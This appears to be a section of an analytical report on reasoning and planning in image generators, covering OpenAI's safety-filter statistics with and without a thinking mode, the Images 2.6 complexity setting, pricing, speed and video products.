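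| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as the ordinary mode. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. A prompt for a gory battle might, for example, yield a battle without the gore. Because of this training, the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning may help the model recognise disguised requests, but testing that would take a thinking model without this training, or an ordinary one with it.

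The filters missed 12.5% of the thinking mode's violating images, compared with 3.9% in the other mode. The miss rate rose by about the same factor as the number of violations fell, so violating images would have reached users at nearly the same rate in either mode. At the other mode's miss rate, the filters would have missed about 18 of the thinking mode's 464 violations instead of 58.

OpenAI doesn't explain the lower catch rate. One likely reason is that the thinking model had already made the obvious requests safe, which left prompts that look harmless. That would fit the prompt filter's drop from 77.2% to 47.8%.

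Grading errors could also contribute. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless images as violations. Those errors would make up about 4% of the violations counted without thinking and 14% of those counted with it, because the thinking mode produces many more harmless images for each violating one. A good filter would let these images through, and the test would count each as a miss. Either way, the lower figure doesn't mean that thinking makes the filters worse.

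The test is also less precise than one with 6,944 different prompts would be, because repeated images from one prompt add less information than images from new prompts. The first run with thinking produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, and the 6,944 images average a little over two per prompt.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares the two models released in September 2026, Sunburst and the faster Flare, with Images 2.0 on another set of adversarial prompts, but doesn't report results with and without thinking separately. Images 2.0 responded with a safe picture 75.2% of the time. OpenAI probably ran it without thinking, since it scored 78.0% without thinking and 93.3% with thinking in the earlier test. Sunburst scored 77.0% and Flare 79.4%. All three models showed the user a violating image for between 1.1% and 1.6% of prompts, and the differences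 were not statistically significant.

### Planning as a setting

Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on November 4, 2026, allows a cleaner comparison. Developers using OpenAI's API can set its "complexity" to low, medium or high. OpenAI defines this as "Computation spent planning the image, independently of rendering quality". A separate quality setting controls fine detail, such as texture and small lettering. Developers can therefore hold quality constant and change only the planning, much as researchers switched BAGEL's think block on and off, although the lowest setting may still include some planning.

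OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, recommends more planning for dense text, complex layouts and relationships between objects. It also warns that higher complexity can slow the model down and introduce unwanted changes. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises starting with low complexity when an edit should change one detail. It adds that planning may make little visible difference when the prompt already sets the layout, text and style. In the controlled tests, too, think blocks helped most when the prompt left something out.

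The prompting guide illustrates the setting with a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship. The prompt leaves the trophy, the uniforms and the lettering to the model. The trophy has a crown at low complexity and a laurel wreath at medium, where crests also appear on the shirts. Both versions have a large "CHAMPIONS" banner in front of the team. At high complexity the sign is in the stands, leaving the foreground clear for the players. The last layout is arguably the best, but OpenAI made only one image at each level, and three images made at the same level with different seeds might have differed as much.

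A fair test would generate many images per level and have people rate them without knowing each image's level. It could show whether planning helps, but not why. Images 2.6 doesn't support the option that returns a summary of a model's reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI can read the plan or replace it with a single sentence, as Xu and colleagues did with BAGEL's plan.

Planning may also involve more than one model. In a conversation, a general language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra can call the image model as a tool, and by default it decides whether to draw a new picture or edit an earlier one. The complexity setting changes only the image model's planning. For SVG files, which are drawings written as code, the setting controls a reference image, and the model that writes the code reasons separately.

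OpenAI has also tested reasoning written inside a picture. To check whether Images 2.5 could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it adapted exams written for language models, told the image model to draw a scratchpad and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, but OpenAI applied the biological safeguards anyway. The test had no version without the scratchpad, so it doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped.

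### Price and speed

A company might prefer planning over search because planning can cost less. At launch, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image from Images 2.0 cost developers $0.006 at low quality, $0.053 at medium and $0.211 at high, according to The Decoder. Text output cost $10 per million tokens.

BAGEL's think blocks averaged 131 words, or about 175 tokens. At OpenAI's rate, a block of that length would cost less than a fifth of a cent, about 3% of the price of a medium-quality image, and a 1,000-token block would cost one cent. Best-of-4 at medium quality costs $0.212, the same as one high-quality image, plus the cost of the verifier. If the verifier's scores correlate 0.5 with true quality, best-of-4 improves quality by half a standard deviation, according to the formula for imperfect verifiers.

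OpenAI charges no separate fee for higher complexity and uses the high setting by default. This suggests that planning takes little compute compared with rendering, as it did in T2I-R1. The evidence is weak, since OpenAI could be absorbing the cost for commercial reasons.

Recent releases have advertised speed more than thinking. Goldman's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) reports that OpenAI's December 2025 image model could generate images up to four times faster than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promises up to 50% lower latency than Images 2.0 and doesn't mention a thinking mode. Sunburst takes longer than Flare and is meant for precise, detailed work. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI claims a further 50% gain in speed, with low-quality images from Flare in as little as six seconds.

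Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* similarly advertises a Flash version that is 2.8 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at medium quality. By contrast, Fortin and Raisinghani describe Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image as better but slower and more expensive than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The Pro model's card also mentions occasional slowness and timeouts.

Fast generation is more valuable at high volume. OpenAI's users made more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 and 4 billion a week in November. Generating eight candidates for each image at the November rate would mean 32 billion a week. Most users look at the picture and ask for changes, so they already act as the verifier, and faster generation lets them try again sooner. OpenAI advises developers to track the cost per accepted image, including retries. An accepted image costs about $0.13 if users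 accept 40% of images that cost $0.053 each, compared with about $0.35 if they accept 60% of images that cost $0.211 each.

Faster products can still use test-time compute. Faster generators need less compute to produce several candidates, and Images 2.6 became faster while keeping its planning at the highest level by default. Companies seem to be reducing the compute used for rendering while keeping the reasoning.

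### Video products

For video, the reasoning step that companies have made visible is the prompt rewriter, which Wan 2.5 lets users switch off.

Outsiders would need a similar switch to separate a language model's contribution from the video model's in newer products such as ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 and Google's Gemini Omni.

Image products are also moving towards video. Images 2.6 can produce short animations. In one of OpenAI's examples, made with planning set to high, a monkey raises and lowers a lantern in nine frames over 1.8 seconds. Developers could vary the planning setting to test whether planning improves motion, for instance by checking how often the lantern returns to its starting position at each level.
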